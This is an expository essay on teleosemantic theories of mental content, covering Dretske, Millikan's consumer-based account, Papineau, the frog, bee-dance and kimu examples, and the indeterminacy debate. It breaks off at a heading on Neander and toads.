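# Teleosemantics and the consumer: what makes an internal state a representation

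## What a theory of representational content has to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about representation. A representation is a state that stands for some condition and can do so correctly or incorrectly, such as a belief that it is raining, a road map, or perhaps a pattern of firing in an animal's brain. Its content is the condition under which it is correct or, for a desire or a command, the condition it directs someone to bring about. Teleosemantic theories explain content through biological function, meaning what the mechanisms that make and use a representation are for.

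A theory of representational content should explain why some states have content when most things have none, and why a given state has the particular content it has. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) separates these two questions. Most of the literature concerns the second.

The meaning of a sentence can be explained by what its speakers take it to mean, but taking a sentence to mean something is itself a mental state with content. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) points out that a regress begins if that state owes its content to a further act of interpretation. Some states must therefore have content in their own right, which philosophers call original intentionality. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) proposes that an acceptable account of content would take the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains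 no word such as "means", "refers" or "believes". Such an account is naturalistic because it explains content in terms of things that have none.

The standard test case is a frog. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, observed that a frog will starve among food that does not move, but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while moving objects in front of the eye. One class of fibre responded when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, but not to changes in the lighting or to the straight edge of a larger object. These fibres did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass before the eye, but responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the team fixed the object to the photograph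 and moved the two together, the response disappeared. The team was tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

The photograph test used no real bug. Suppose that someone flicks a dark pellet past a frog. The fibres fire, the tongue shoots out, and the frog swallows something useless. We would naturally say that the frog's internal state was wrong about what was there. Yet light struck the retina, neurons fired and muscles contracted, exactly as they do when the frog catches a fly, and we could describe the whole episode in physical terms without mentioning a mistake. A theory of content has to explain what makes the state wrong. Philosophers call this kind of error misrepresentation, and many of them hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not be a representation.

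### Resemblance, causes and correlations

Fodor briefly discusses the old idea that representations resemble what they represent. Resemblance is not enough for representation because it runs both ways: a sitter resembles their portrait but does not represent it. Resemblance also fails to single out one object, whereas the thought of *this tiger* is about one animal, however many others look just like it.

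Causation does better on both counts, since it has a direction and holds between particular things. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents cats if cats, and only cats, cause it. Suppose a small fox causes the state in Joan. She seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat, but on the crude theory she has not. Foxes are now among the causes of the state, so its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right that one is there. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a truth, which is known as the disjunction problem. In Fodor's general form, situations of type S usually cause state R, and situations of type T sometimes do. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. If content follows the best correlation, R means "S or T", and the cases where T caused it are no longer errors.

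Fred Dretske, whose book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) did most to bring the idea of information into this debate, started from a much stricter relation than causing. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition. Let k be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

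P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is 1, so a probability of 0.99 is not enough.

Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal that gave F and G a probability of 0.91 each would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but it might not carry the information that s is both, since the joint probability can fall below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if no single link lost it. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. And information would no longer give knowledge. If a ball is drawn blind from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is above 0.9, but nobody knows that it is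 red.

The drawback is that false information becomes impossible. Dretske is happy to accept this, and says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But if pellets can also set off the frog's fibres, then the probability of a fly, given the firing, is below 1, and the firing never carries the information that a fly is there, even when one is. At most it carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there, which is also true when the frog responds to a pellet. Either way, the frog's response to the pellet doesn't count as an error.

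Because beliefs can be false, Dretske identified a belief's content with the information it has the function of carrying, even if it fails to carry that information on a particular occasion. A blue patch on a map has the function of indicating water, so it still means water when a careless map-maker puts it over dry land. Dretske proposed that brain states acquire their functions through learning. For example, a child learns to respond to birds with a teacher's corrections, and in the process develops a state whose function is to carry information about birds. If an aeroplane later triggers that state and the child says "bird", the state misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

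Fodor thought the appeal to a learning period ingenious but hopeless. Nothing clearly marks when the learning period ends. An innate state, as the frog's presumably is, has no learning period and so could never be false. The most serious problem is that the child would also have said "bird" if an aeroplane had flown past during the lessons, since by assumption aeroplanes have that effect. The training therefore linked the word to birds or aeroplanes, so the disjunction returns. One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and intentions are among the things the theory was supposed to explain.

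Perhaps the problem is the demand for certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, an early comment on Dretske, objected to requiring a probability of 1, and Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that hardly any signal in nature meets this requirement. Even a ringing doorbell doesn't guarantee that someone is at the door, because children sometimes ring and run away. Scarantino instead proposes that a signal carries information about a state of affairs when it changes the probability of that state of affairs, given some background data. This weaker relation, called correlational information, is everywhere and comes in degrees. It also allows a signal to raise the probability that a fly is present when there is no fly.

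Firing in the frog's optic nerve raises the probability of flies, but also of pellets, daylight and warm weather, so a theory based on probability needs a way to select one of these as the content. Several recent theories choose the condition with the strongest statistical connection to the state. Artiga and Sebastián test this rule on mimicry in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks and flies like a honeybee, and its predators leave it alone. Suppose that a predator's avoidance state occurs at 60 per cent of its encounters with either insect, and that droneflies make up 60 per cent of the two populations together. Out of 100 encounters, 24 bees and 36 droneflies set off the state. If the state means "bee", it is wrong more often than it is right, which seems possible. But the rule cannot assign the content "bee", because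 the state tracks bees no better than droneflies. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, the state would track droneflies better, and the rule would make "dronefly" its content. It would then be hard to explain why the predator avoids an insect that it represents as harmless food.

A defender can say instead that the state's content is "bee-looking thing". That may be right for animals with simple minds, but it is a poor account of people, who can think about bees even where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

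### Functions that go unperformed

The point of the avoidance, which is to keep clear of stings, favours "bee" in this example. Fodor was also led to purpose when he tried to repair the causal theory by adding "in normal circumstances". A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero while the current flows, and everyone agrees that the reading is wrong, because everyone knows what a voltmeter is for. By contrast, the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with the temperatures of the air and the wearer's body. Nothing seems to settle whether it represents the air temperature, with a normal body as the background condition, or the body temperature, with normal air as the background condition. The reason seems to be that the coin's diameter is not for measuring anything. Appealing to "normal" circumstances helps settle what something represents only if it has a purpose. The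 voltmeter gets its purpose from its makers' intentions, but a naturalistic theory needs a purpose that nobody intended.

Biology appears to supply one. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the selected-effect account of functions, which most teleosemantic theorists adopt, this is because of the heart's evolutionary history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, whereas the noise did not contribute. Karen Neander gave an influential definition in 1991, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

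On this account an item can have a function that it does not perform. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, and a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because it has the same history as any other pineal gland. Millikan made this a main argument for appealing to history, since analyses that consider only what an item can do now have trouble with items that cannot perform their function. The chief rival account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, identifies the function of a part with its contribution to some activity of the whole system. An arrested heart contributes nothing to circulation, so it is hard to see what function it is failing to perform. Some of Cummins's allies answer that biology can manage without a notion of malfunction, and others that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning.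 The statistical answer fits badly with Papineau's example of sperm, which plainly have the function of fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

Paul Sheldon Davies denies that appealing to history explains malfunction any better. He argues that a trait which lacks the selected capacity does not belong to the functional kind, and so cannot malfunction as a member of it. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2016) replies with conditions of membership that a trait can meet even when it cannot perform its function. The selected-effect account is useful here only if some reply of this sort is right, because the teleosemantic account of error depends on the possibility of malfunction.

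"Wrong" and "failure" are used descriptively here. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump describes what hearts did in the past that explains why they are present now, and no "ought" follows from it.

### The teleosemantic proposal

Teleosemantic theories propose that a state can have content without being true in the same way that something can have a function without performing it. In David Papineau's formulation, a representation is a state whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways appropriate to a certain condition. That condition is its content, and the representation is true if the condition obtains and false otherwise. The idea appeared in 1984 in work by Ruth Millikan, Papineau and Fodor, and from 1986 in Dretske's writings, where a representation is a state that has the function of indicating something. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*,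 counts the treatment of error as the advantage of these theories over their naturalistic rivals. Teleosemantic theories are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend partly on its past. An exact duplicate assembled by chance, known as "Swampman", would therefore at first have no thoughts about anything.

Fodor saw a difficulty in the version he was proposing. Suppose that a mechanism's function is to produce R when, and only when, S obtains. Then R can be false only when the mechanism is functioning abnormally, so every false belief must come from a breakdown. That looks much too strong. The frog's eye has not broken down when it responds to a pellet. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A needless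 glance upwards does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal, so a monkey that calls at every fast-moving shadow may be working perfectly even when it calls at a cloud and the call is false.

Papineau explains the call's content by how the monkeys that hear it respond. They look up, which helps them only if there is an eagle. The content comes from what this response needs in order to help them, regardless of what prompted the caller. This is the reason for dividing a representational system into a producer, a signal and a consumer. The producer is the mechanism whose function is to make the signal under certain conditions. The signal is the physical state or event that carries the content, such as a call, a hormone or a burst of spikes. The consumer is the mechanism whose function is to act on the signal it receives. In vervets, the producer and consumer are two animals. In the frog,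 they are two parts of one animal: the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue consumes it.

The consumer also stops the regress that the problem began with. It interprets the signal, in a thin sense, by acting in a way that suits one condition rather than another, and it can do this without a further thought that has its own content. It also does not need to be aware of anything, because having content is different from being conscious. Papineau rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that original intentionality comes from consciousness.

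A consumer-based account treats the pellet case roughly as follows. The tongue mechanism exists because it got food into earlier frogs, which it did when there was food where the signal directed the tongue. This time there is only a pellet there, so the signal is false, even though the eye, nerve and tongue have all worked as they usually do. This verdict assumes that the signal's content is "food" or "fly" rather than "small, dark, moving thing". That assumption is disputed, and if the content is "small, dark, moving thing", the signal is true.

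## How the consumer fixes what a signal means in Millikan's theory

Ruth Millikan developed the most influential consumer-based theory of content in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and gave a shorter version in "Biosemantics" (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the theory to two core claims. First, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has designed to cooperate. Second, a representation's content is the condition it must match for the consumer to perform its function the way earlier consumers did.

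When a beaver notices danger, for example, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The producer is the mechanism in the first beaver that makes the splash, and the consumer is the mechanism in the others that responds to it. Diving wastes energy when there is no danger. It helped the ancestors of today's beavers only when danger was nearby, so the splash represents danger.

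Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, states the theory more exactly. Take a producer P, a signal R and a consumer C. Then R represents the condition S if:

1. P has the function of helping C by producing R when S obtains;
2. C has the function of bringing about some effect E; and
3. the least detailed Normal explanation of how C has brought about E mentions S.

For the beavers, E is escaping from danger. The third clause largely determines what R means, and it depends on a technical term.

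### What "Normal" means

Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital letter to distinguish it from "usual". A Normal explanation describes how a mechanism performed its function on the past occasions when it succeeded, and Normal conditions are those that this explanation has to mention. For sperm, they include the presence of an egg, even though that is rare.

Such explanations can be more or less detailed. In Artiga's example, the least detailed explanation of how hearts circulate blood includes oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A fuller one would add the source of the impulses, and a complete one would add constant gravity. Using the least detailed explanation keeps most background conditions out of the content, but perhaps not all. Frogs needed oxygen every time they caught a fly, but nobody wants to say that the signal to the tongue represents the oxygen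 level. Several interpreters reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, meaning conditions that the consumer does not need, and that do not Normally hold, when the signal is absent. This excludes oxygen, which was present whether or not the frog's optic nerve was firing.

The theory also needs the notion of a Normal explanation to deal with luck. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and drinks from it. Its belief was still false. Beliefs of this kind have the function of fitting behaviour to where the water is, and this one did not. A consumer can therefore succeed when the signal is false, but not in the Normal way.

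### The bee dance and the mapping rule

Most signals belong to a set whose members vary in systematic ways. Even a beaver's splash varies in its time and place, and a splash here and now represents danger here and now. Honeybees have a richer system, in which a bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the length of the waggling run corresponds to the distance. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that watch her are the consumers. In the past, the consumers' flights brought back food when there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance, so the dance represents that there is nectar at that place.

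Millikan calls the correspondence a mapping rule. It preserves structure: if a dance is 10 degrees further from the vertical, the nectar should be 10 degrees further from the direction of the sun. In symbols, let I(x) be the direction that corresponds to a dance x, let f turn a dance by 10 degrees, and let g turn a direction by 10 degrees. Then

I(f(x)) = g(I(x)).

Turning the dance and then applying the rule gives the same direction as applying the rule first and then turning the result. Mathematicians call a one-to-one mapping of this kind an isomorphism.

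Millikan sometimes writes as if this mapping were the basic relation of representing, and as if functions were needed only to explain how a representation can be false. Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Five dances can be paired with five distances in 120 ways, and each pairing is an isomorphism between the two sets. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, replies that the objection does not apply to Millikan's theory, because the consumers' behaviour picks out one of the pairings. He illustrates this with two invented rules for distance.

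| Number of waggles | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The first rule follows a formula, 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, while the second looks like a random list. But if bees had evolved to fly the distances in the second list, and had found nectar at those distances often enough, three waggles would represent nectar at 60 metres. The meaning of a dance depends on how the bees respond to it and what made that response successful.

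The neat rule has one advantage over the list, which is that it gives content to new dances. If a single mechanism makes the bees fly 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, then six waggles represent nectar at 50 metres even if no bee has ever danced six. Millikan wants her theory to cover such cases, so that a dance at 84 degrees has a content even if, by chance, no bee ever danced at that angle before. On Shea's reading, new dances have content because the bees' mechanisms work systematically, and the mere existence of an isomorphism adds nothing.

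### Magnets that point away from oxygen

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. Magnetic north attracts the magnets, which direct the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, away from the oxygen that would poison them. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria up to their death. Dretske, who brought the example into the debate in 1986, thought it looked like a natural case of misrepresentation. But he saw that we can describe the magnets' function in two ways. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bar magnet has caused an error. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, there has been no error, because the magnets are lined up with the field as they should be.

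Millikan asks what the magnets do for the bacterium, as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain. The consumer is the mechanism that moves the bacterium where the magnets pull it. Moving north is of no use in itself, but this mechanism has kept bacteria alive because the pull was towards water with little oxygen. On a purely causal theory, the magnets would more plausibly represent the magnetic field, since oxygen has no effect on them.

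The consumer determines what the signal means because the magnets match the local field in the same way whether the bacterium lives or dies. That match therefore can't explain why following the pull sometimes works and sometimes fails, but the position of the oxygen can. A more detailed explanation includes the earth's magnetic field as the reason the pull was so often in the right direction. The least detailed explanation can leave out the field, because bacteria that reached the same water by other means would have done just as well.

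The same reasoning applies to vision. When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly produces an image on the frog's retina. The frog's signal carries information about the fly, the light and the image, but only the fly feeds the frog. Dretske tried to pick out the distant object without relying on a consumer. He noticed that even if the bacteria could also detect oxygen-free water by its dimness, their state might just indicate "magnetic north or dim light". He therefore required that a creature be able to learn an unlimited number of new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be the content. This requirement seems to deny content to innate perception, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. Millikan's solution works for both innate and learned signals.

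### Signals that are usually false

Vervet monkeys look up when they hear an eagle alarm, run into trees for a leopard alarm and look down for a snake alarm. Each call represents the predator that the monkeys' response protects them from, even if that predator is rarely there.

Suppose that a predator is present on 1 alarm in 10. Fleeing saves 100 units when it is there and wastes 1 unit when it is not. The expected gain from fleeing, compared with ignoring the alarm, is

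0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 units per alarm.

Selection would favour monkeys that flee, although nine alarms in ten are false. More generally, if p is the probability of a predator given the alarm, B the benefit of fleeing from a real one and K the cost of fleeing for nothing, fleeing pays when

p > K / (B + K).

Here the threshold is 1/101, so the response would still pay if 99 alarms in 100 were false.

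These figures also show why the call should not be taken to mean "predator or moving shadow", which would make every alarm true. Over ten alarms, the one real predator contributes a gain of 100 units and the nine shadows a loss of 9. Monkeys listen to the call because of the one alarm that was right, despite the nine that were wrong. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, makes the same point about the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

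The call does need some connection with predators. If predators were just as common when nobody was calling, fleeing would be just as useful at any other moment, and listening would give no advantage. But the connection can be so weak that most calls are caused by something other than a predator.

### Describing and directing at once

So far the signals have seemed to describe things. But an alarm call also gets monkeys to act, so it could equally well mean "flee!". Millikan thinks the call is both a description and an instruction.

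Millikan begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use a list of groceries as an inventory of what is in the bag or as a shopping list. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list. The inventory is descriptive and the shopping list is directive. On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if it has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if that condition has to hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the Normal way.

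A hen's food call meets both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has directive content, roughly "come here and eat". The chicks benefit only if there is food, so it also has descriptive content, roughly "there is food here". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. The bee dance is another example, since it represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

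Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once, are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands. An animal can't use a pure description without a goal, or pursue a goal without information about how to reach it. Combining the two takes some form of inference, but a chick can respond to its mother's call without any. Bees may not be quite this simple, since Millikan cites evidence that they have an internal map and ignore a dance for nectar in a place where they have previously found a large body of water. But if a bee only ever uses a nectar mark on its map to fly there, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. Human intentions may be a sophisticated case. My intention to go to Leeds tomorrow guides what I do and also describes my future, so I can plan around it.

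Artiga argues that the idea applies to too many representations. By the definition above, every representation has a condition S that its consumer needs and an effect E that it helps the consumer produce. If having S is enough for descriptive content and having E is enough for directive content, every representation must have both kinds of content. But Millikan takes ordinary beliefs to be purely descriptive and desires purely directive.

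The obvious reply is that a belief can lead to any number of actions, so it doesn't direct anyone to do a particular thing. Artiga thinks this reply would leave the belief's descriptive content undetermined too, because the theory identifies that content by asking what the consumer needs in order to bring about a particular E. I think this is a real difficulty for the definition as it stands, because the examples that make the definition plausible are all signals with one fixed response.

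### Papineau's version: beliefs and desires

Papineau's theory is better suited to creatures whose beliefs can serve many purposes. He starts with desires, which represent the effects they have the biological function of producing, such as getting water into the body. A belief represents, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. If I want food and a belief makes me go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed.

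In his 2016 paper Papineau treats this as a special case of a general scheme. If a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a representation with behaviour B, the representation's content is the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Desires are consumers, each with its own end. This may help with Artiga's problem, because the end can change between occasions while the condition stays the same. Artiga could answer that a belief then directs us to satisfy whichever desire is active. But that command would be the same for every belief, so it would not be much of an alternative to the belief's descriptive content.

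One difficulty is that we never act on a single belief. My trip to the fridge succeeds only if there is food in it and the fridge is where I think it is, and the simple formula doesn't determine which condition belongs to which belief. Papineau responds by assigning conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing the sets. My belief about where the fridge is also guides me when I want to clean it, and then it doesn't matter whether there is food inside. Even so, true beliefs don't strictly guarantee success, which also depends on things like gravity that I may have no beliefs about. Desires are a problem too, because John may want to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, and no such desire has ever been selected for anything. Papineau can reply that new desires are built from concepts that already have content from their role in older desires, but the details still need working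 out.

A further question is which of the consumer's effects fixes what the signal represents. A frog catches an insect, swallows it, digests it and goes on to reproduce. We could say that its signal represents a flying insect, something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients, or something that helps it to reproduce. Papineau appeals to specific functions, an idea he takes from Neander. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where we treat it as a single part. A heart that pumps has done its job even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, a prey-catching system has done its job when the frog has an insect in its mouth, even if the frog cannot swallow it. Papineau concludes that the signal represents a flying insect, whereas Millikan says it represents "frog food". Papineau had argued in 2003 that nothing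 settled the matter, and critics still dispute whether specific functions remove all the indeterminacy.

Papineau also considers beliefs that are useful because they are false. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and this has the function of making them more enterprising. The belief then seems to do its job precisely when it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions, as earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool. One is to encourage enterprise. The other is to guide action towards what we want, and only this function settles the belief's content. Someone who overestimates their standing, and so enters a popularity contest to win $100, will probably not get the money.

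This account of beliefs does not apply to every signal. Frogs apparently have no general system in which beliefs serve desires, since damage to their visual system can disrupt prey-catching while leaving other visually guided behaviour intact. Papineau once doubted whether we should speak of representation outside language and everyday psychology, but he later allowed it much more widely.

### The kimus

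Paul Pietroski devised a story in 1992 to show that theories of this kind assign the wrong contents. The kimus are colour-blind animals whose only enemies, the snorfs, hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that produces an internal state, B, in response to red things. Kimus with this mechanism enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Snorfs are bad at climbing, so these kimus survive and the mechanism spreads.

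B helped a kimu only when it led the kimu away from snorfs, since seeing red did no good in itself. So on Millikan's theory, B represents something like "no snorfs that way". Pietroski thinks that B obviously represents red. He points out that if someone planted a red flag among snorfs, the kimus would eagerly join them. The kimus may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one, so it seems odd to say that they have thoughts about where snorfs are.

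Millikan accepts this consequence. She argues that a state need not represent its cause. If it had to, a tortoise could never represent that there was food in some direction, since it can't see that a plant is nutritious. On her view, the kimus that run to the flag are in a false state, which is why their behaviour goes so badly wrong. Carolyn Price defends the same verdict on the grounds that avoiding snorfs is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. That argument seems weaker to me, because wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill, and scientists who study vision may not need to make animals look reasonable.

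Papineau's reply explains why the story is so persuasive. We naturally imagine the kimus with eyes like ours, which would let them use redness to find apples or avoid blood. If B served many purposes like these, then the condition that made all of them succeed might well be that something red was there, and the theory could say so. If B does nothing except send kimus up hills at dawn, it is much less clear that it represents redness. (By Papineau's own test of the most immediate useful effect, it might mean "high ground that way".)

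Despite this reply, Neander and Peter Schulte's objection remains that consumer-based theories fit badly with mainstream theories of vision, which hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features first, and properties that matter for survival only afterwards. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal can represent the properties that matter for survival without first representing surface features. On Neander's own theory, a signal's content depends instead on what its producer has the function of responding to, so the kimus do represent red.

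### Whether functions give truth conditions

A more basic objection is that functions never produce content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in books published in 2013 and 2017, accept that features of the world reliably cause certain internal states, that these states guide behaviour, and that natural selection favoured them for these reasons. But they think a state can have the job of guiding a frog's response to flies without representing, truly or falsely, that a fly is there. They call the task of explaining such representation the Hard Problem of Content. They conclude that basic minds have no content, and that content depends on social practices. Hutto had already sketched a "modest biosemantic theory" of content without truth conditions in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998).

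Their objection contains two demands, as Mann and Pain (2021) point out in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. One is that a representation should be capable of being true or false. The other is that it should represent its object in one particular way rather than another.

Mann and Pain accept the first demand and argue that Millikan meets it. Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemantics starts with a correlation, such as the one between smoke and fire, and adds a function. A state with the function of correlating with fire would not obviously be true or false, and Mann and Pain allow that this might be a problem for theories like Dretske's. But Millikan's mapping rules are not existing correlations. The number of rings in a tree corresponds to its age whether or not anyone uses the rings to date it. The match between a bee's dance and the position of nectar is different, because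 dancers and followers evolved together and the followers' response settles what a dance has to match. A dance can then fail to match anything, and so be false. It can also be true by accident, if the dancer's nervous system misfires and there happens to be nectar in the right place. Truth explains why the followers succeed when the system works as designed, and falsity helps explain why they fail.

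Some critics reply that this still falls short of truth. Michael Rescorla says the burden of proof is on those who think a match between signals and the world, together with a function, is enough. As Mann and Pain observe, he doesn't say what else is needed. John Haugeland offers a more definite argument. He imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies, since most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Because of a limitation in their eyes, the birds also avoid a harmless butterfly with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland says we cannot call this a mistake, because every normal bird of the species responds this way. But a consumer-based theory can call it a mistake, because avoiding a butterfly helps the bird only if the butterfly is poisonous. On that theory, the whole species is wrong about the striped ones. The theory does not show that the birds mistake the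 stripes for yellow, however, and Haugeland may be right that such a mistake would require abilities they lack.

The dispute here may be mostly about words. Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan that the frog's state is directed at flies and can fail to do its job, and they also explain the failure by the state's function. Unlike her, they don't call the condition for success a truth condition.

Hutto and Myin's second demand raises a more substantial disagreement. A person can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is bright, although both are the planet Venus. Many philosophers explain this by saying that the person thinks of Venus in two ways. Selection seems unable to make such distinctions. If it favoured a mechanism for catching flies, and flies are the small dark things around the pond, it also favoured a mechanism for catching those small dark things. Mann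 and Pain reply that Millikan need not accept the demand, because she explains the Venus cases without appealing to ways of thinking. Her explanation is controversial for human beliefs. Even if it fails there, Hutto and Myin would still have to show that a frog needs to think about flies in a particular way before it can be wrong about one.

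## Whether content also depends on how the signal is produced

In 1989 Millikan claimed that examining the consumer should be enough to work out what a signal means. On this view, the producer's job is to make signs that are true "as the consumer reads the language" (the passage appears in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*). Many of her critics, and some of her allies, think the producer contributes more. They mainly object that the consumer's needs either don't settle the content of simple signals or assign them the wrong content.

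### Why selection does not choose

Nobody disputes the outline of how the frog's signal to its tongue evolved. Small, dark, moving things set it off, most of those things were flies, the flies were food, and the food nourished frogs that went on to reproduce. Each step suggests a different content for the signal, and the choice among them affects when the frog counts as wrong.

| Suppose the signal means | Pellet | Edible beetle | Poisoned fly | Good fly, but the frog is too ill to digest it |
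|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, dark, moving thing | true | true | true | true |
| fly | false | false | true | true |
| food | false | true | false | true |
| something that will nourish me | false | true | false | false |

The frog snaps in all four cases, so we cannot determine which row is right by watching it. Fodor argued that we cannot determine this by appealing to natural selection either, if flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together around the pond.

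The problem remains even when the two sometimes come apart, as Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows with some probability theory. An invented case gives the idea. Out of 100 small, dark, moving things, 80 are flies and 20 are bits of debris, and the frog snaps at all of them. A fly is worth 10 units of fitness and a wasted snap costs 1. Described as a fly detector, the frog's mechanism has made 80 hits and 20 false alarms:

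80 × 10 − 20 × 1 = 780.

Described as a detector of small, dark, moving things, it has made 100 hits, worth 7.8 units each on average:

100 × 7.8 = 780.

Selection depends on the total, and the total is the same whichever snaps we call mistakes.

Neander found that indeterminacy also arises because useful traits have long chains of useful effects. In her example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen. They can then live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, which makes them better fed and healthier. The new haemoglobin spread because of the whole chain, and it isn't obvious which effect is its function. In the same way, the frog's visual system spread because it responded to small, dark things and because this got the frog food.

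Some philosophers accept that there is no answer. Daniel Dennett thinks indeterminacy is harmless in such a simple creature. Papineau used to hold that content was indeterminate in any animal without beliefs and desires, but gave up this view in his 2016 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman (2021) compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and sees no reason why it should spread to human beliefs. He adds that it would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

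Nicholas Agar instead includes all the relevant properties in the content, which becomes "small, dark, moving frog food". This answer is definite, but it is easy to devise a theory that gives definite answers. As Neander remarked, a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would have no indeterminacy at all. It is also hard to see where Agar's list should stop, since many other things had to be true of a fly for it to benefit a frog.

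### Infected flies and fertile hoverflies

On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal means "frog food". Its content leaves out being small and dark because those properties never nourished a frog. Neander objected that frogs also never benefited from catching an infected fly, or a fly beside a hungry crow, so the signal should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

To answer this objection, Millikan turned to the producer. Her example is the male hoverfly, which has a detector that fires when a shadow of a certain shape and speed crosses its retina. The male then darts after what is often a female. He will have offspring only if she is fertile and lives long enough to reproduce, but Millikan denies that his signal represents any of this. The signal could represent fertility only if his visual system had the function of making signals that match fertile females. To have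 that function, the system would need some sign of fertility to work with, and Millikan says it never encounters one.

Martínez replies that signs of fertility are easy to find if a sign only has to raise a probability. Suppose that a female is nearby on 10 per cent of occasions. The detector fires on 90 per cent of these, whether or not the female is fertile, and on 5 per cent of the others. Overall it fires 13.5 per cent of the time, but when a fertile female is nearby it fires 90 per cent of the time. Its firing therefore raises the probability that a fertile female is nearby, even though it does not distinguish fertile females from infertile ones.

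Millikan has a stricter test in mind. If a hoverfly is present, the firing makes it more likely that it is female, but if a female is present, the firing doesn't make it more likely that she is fertile. Martínez finds this choice of comparisons arbitrary, because the firing also makes it more likely that a hoverfly that is present is a *fertile* female. Millikan suggested to him in correspondence that she could accept "fertile female" as the content and stop there. He thinks the same reasoning would lead her to "fertile female who won't be eaten first".

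The stricter test also seems to cause a problem that Martínez does not mention. Given that something small, dark and moving is in front of the frog, the firing does not make it any more likely that the thing is food, because the eye responds only to features like size, shade and movement. So if the test excludes fertility from the content of the hoverfly's signal, it should also exclude food from the content of the frog's. The frog's signal would then represent "small, dark, moving thing", which is the content Millikan rejects.

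### Neander and the toads

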